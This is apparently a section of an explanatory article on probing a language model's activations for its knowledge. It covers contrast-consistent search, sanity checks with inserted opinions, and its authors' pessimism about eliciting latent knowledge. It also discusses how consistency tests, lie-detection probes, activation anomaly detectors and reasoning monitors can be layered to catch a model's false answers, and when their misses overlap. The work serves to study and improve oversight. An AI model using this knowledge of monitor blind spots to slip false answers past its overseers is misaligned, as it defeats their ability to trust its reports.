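### Checks before trusting a probe

Farquhar and colleagues offer their experiments with inserted words and opinions as sanity checks for any method meant to find knowledge. A probe with 52% accuracy might just be bad, but if it also matches the inserted opinion 97% of the time, it has found the wrong feature.

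When the competing property mostly coincides with truth, the overall scores are less informative. In the 100-question example, the probe would match one of the two on 100% of the questions and the other on 95%, whichever it had found. The researcher should look only at the five questions on which truth and belief differ, because a truth probe gets all five right and a belief probe gets none.

The team said a method should show that its feature is not also associated with some property other than knowledge, and that the feature is specific to the model's own knowledge. The first is impossible to show completely, because each test covers only the properties someone thought of. Role-play experiments such as those of von Klinski and colleagues address the second, at least for characters described in the prompt.

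Five of the six authors also pooled their estimates of how useful this line of work would be. They were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for aligning AI systems, and 70% confident that the same is true of label-free consistency methods in general. They had returned to their earlier view that a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge is between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", though partial solutions may be feasible.

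These are one team's judgements from the end of 2023. Later studies support the first, finding CCS less accurate than other methods and no more reliable. The second is harder to assess, because the label-free method of Wen and colleagues has performed well but relies little on logical consistency.

### One screen among several

Consistency tests can be worth keeping even if they don't identify truth. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can be useful without being more accurate than existing sources, as long as it makes different errors. If two tests each miss 30% of a model's false answers and their misses are unrelated, only 9% get past both. If both tests instead follow the supervisor's belief, they miss the same answers and the second adds nothing. A consistency test is therefore most useful alongside methods with other weaknesses, such as probes trained on recognised lies, detectors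 of unusual activations, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

Consistency could also help people decide which questions to check. Suppose a search of the activations finds both directions in the 100-question example, without indicating which is which. The two directions give different answers to five questions. Finding the correct answer to any one of those five would be enough to choose between them, while a question picked at random would help only 5% of the time.

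This works only if truth is on the list and someone can settle at least one of the disputed questions. If no expert can, researchers may have to wait for an answer, for example by seeing whether a prediction comes true.
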